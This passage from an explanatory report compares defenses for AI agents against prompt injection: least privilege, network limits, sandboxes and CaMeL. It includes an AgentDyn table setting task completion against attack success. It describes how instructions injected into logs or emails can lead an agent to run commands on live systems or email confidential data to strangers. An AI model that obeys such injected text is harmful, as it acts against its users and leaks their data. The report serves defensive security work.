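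The principle of least privilege is to give each program only the permissions its task requires. It doesn't depend on recognizing an injection, and in each of the main repository cases, removing one permission would have stopped the attack or its worst effects. An agent that explains build failures can have read-only access to the logs and no keys for the live system. If it follows an instruction injected into a log, any command it runs to change the live system will fail.

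Network limits make it harder to steal data or fetch more instructions. An agent that installs packages may need to reach one package server and nothing else. The limits have to include domain name lookups.

A sandbox isolates the agent's programs from the rest of the computer. Tallam and Miller note that sandboxes contain malicious code well but don't prevent misuse of permitted functions. If the agent may send email, an injected instruction can make it email confidential data to a stranger, and the sandbox will allow it. CaMeL can block that email because it tracks where the data came from. The two defenses complement each other, since a sandbox can contain a program whose inner workings CaMeL doesn't track.

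These limits take effort to set up and sometimes block legitimate work, but they are worth having because approval prompts and lists of allowed commands have both failed in published tests. Better training doesn't replace them either, and Dhouib and colleagues say that RAISED is no substitute for access control and sandboxing.

### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

The main objection to strict separation is that many tasks can't be planned in advance, because the next step depends on what the agent reads, such as an error message that names a missing package. An agent that can't act on what it has just read will fail at these tasks, and its low attack success rate will be partly due to how little it does.

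Li and colleagues built AgentDyn to test this. They found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way, so a defense can score well there just by sticking to the original plan. All 60 AgentDyn tasks require it. These are the results for GPT-4o, except for Meta SecAlign, which is a model of its own:

| Defense | Tasks done, no attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
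| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 63.3% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 55.0% | 9.0% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL also completed no tasks with the other three models in the main comparison. Tool Filter removes tools that seem unnecessary at the start, often including ones the agent needs later. Progent adjusts the agent's permissions during the task but had trouble assigning them correctly among so many tools. DRIFT also starts from a plan but has a validator that can approve changes to it, which may be why it kept more than half of GPT-4o's normal performance.

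One reply is that AgentDyn is at the opposite extreme from AgentDojo, with no tasks that an agent could plan in advance. Real work includes plenty of tasks that can be planned, such as summarizing last night's errors or labeling new issues. Li and colleagues also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, because the agents otherwise kept stopping. In practice, a CaMeL-style agent could ask the user to approve a new plan when it reaches an unexpected step, though users may approve too readily.

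A plan can also allow for more than one outcome. If the user expects a verification code, the privileged model can include a step that takes the code from a particular sender's email and enters it. Better models should anticipate more of these situations, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the strongest models completed only modestly fewer tasks under their design. But no planner can anticipate everything, and letting an agent follow any new instruction it finds would make it vulnerable to prompt injection again.

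The objection is strongest for coding agents, because almost every command they run depends on what the last one printed. For them, a model trained to resist injections, a check on each action and a sandbox without valuable keys seem more practical than a fixed plan. The reply works better for build pipelines and scheduled jobs, where the steps rarely change and often nobody is watching. If such a job fails because of an unexpected instruction in a log, an engineer can investigate the next morning.
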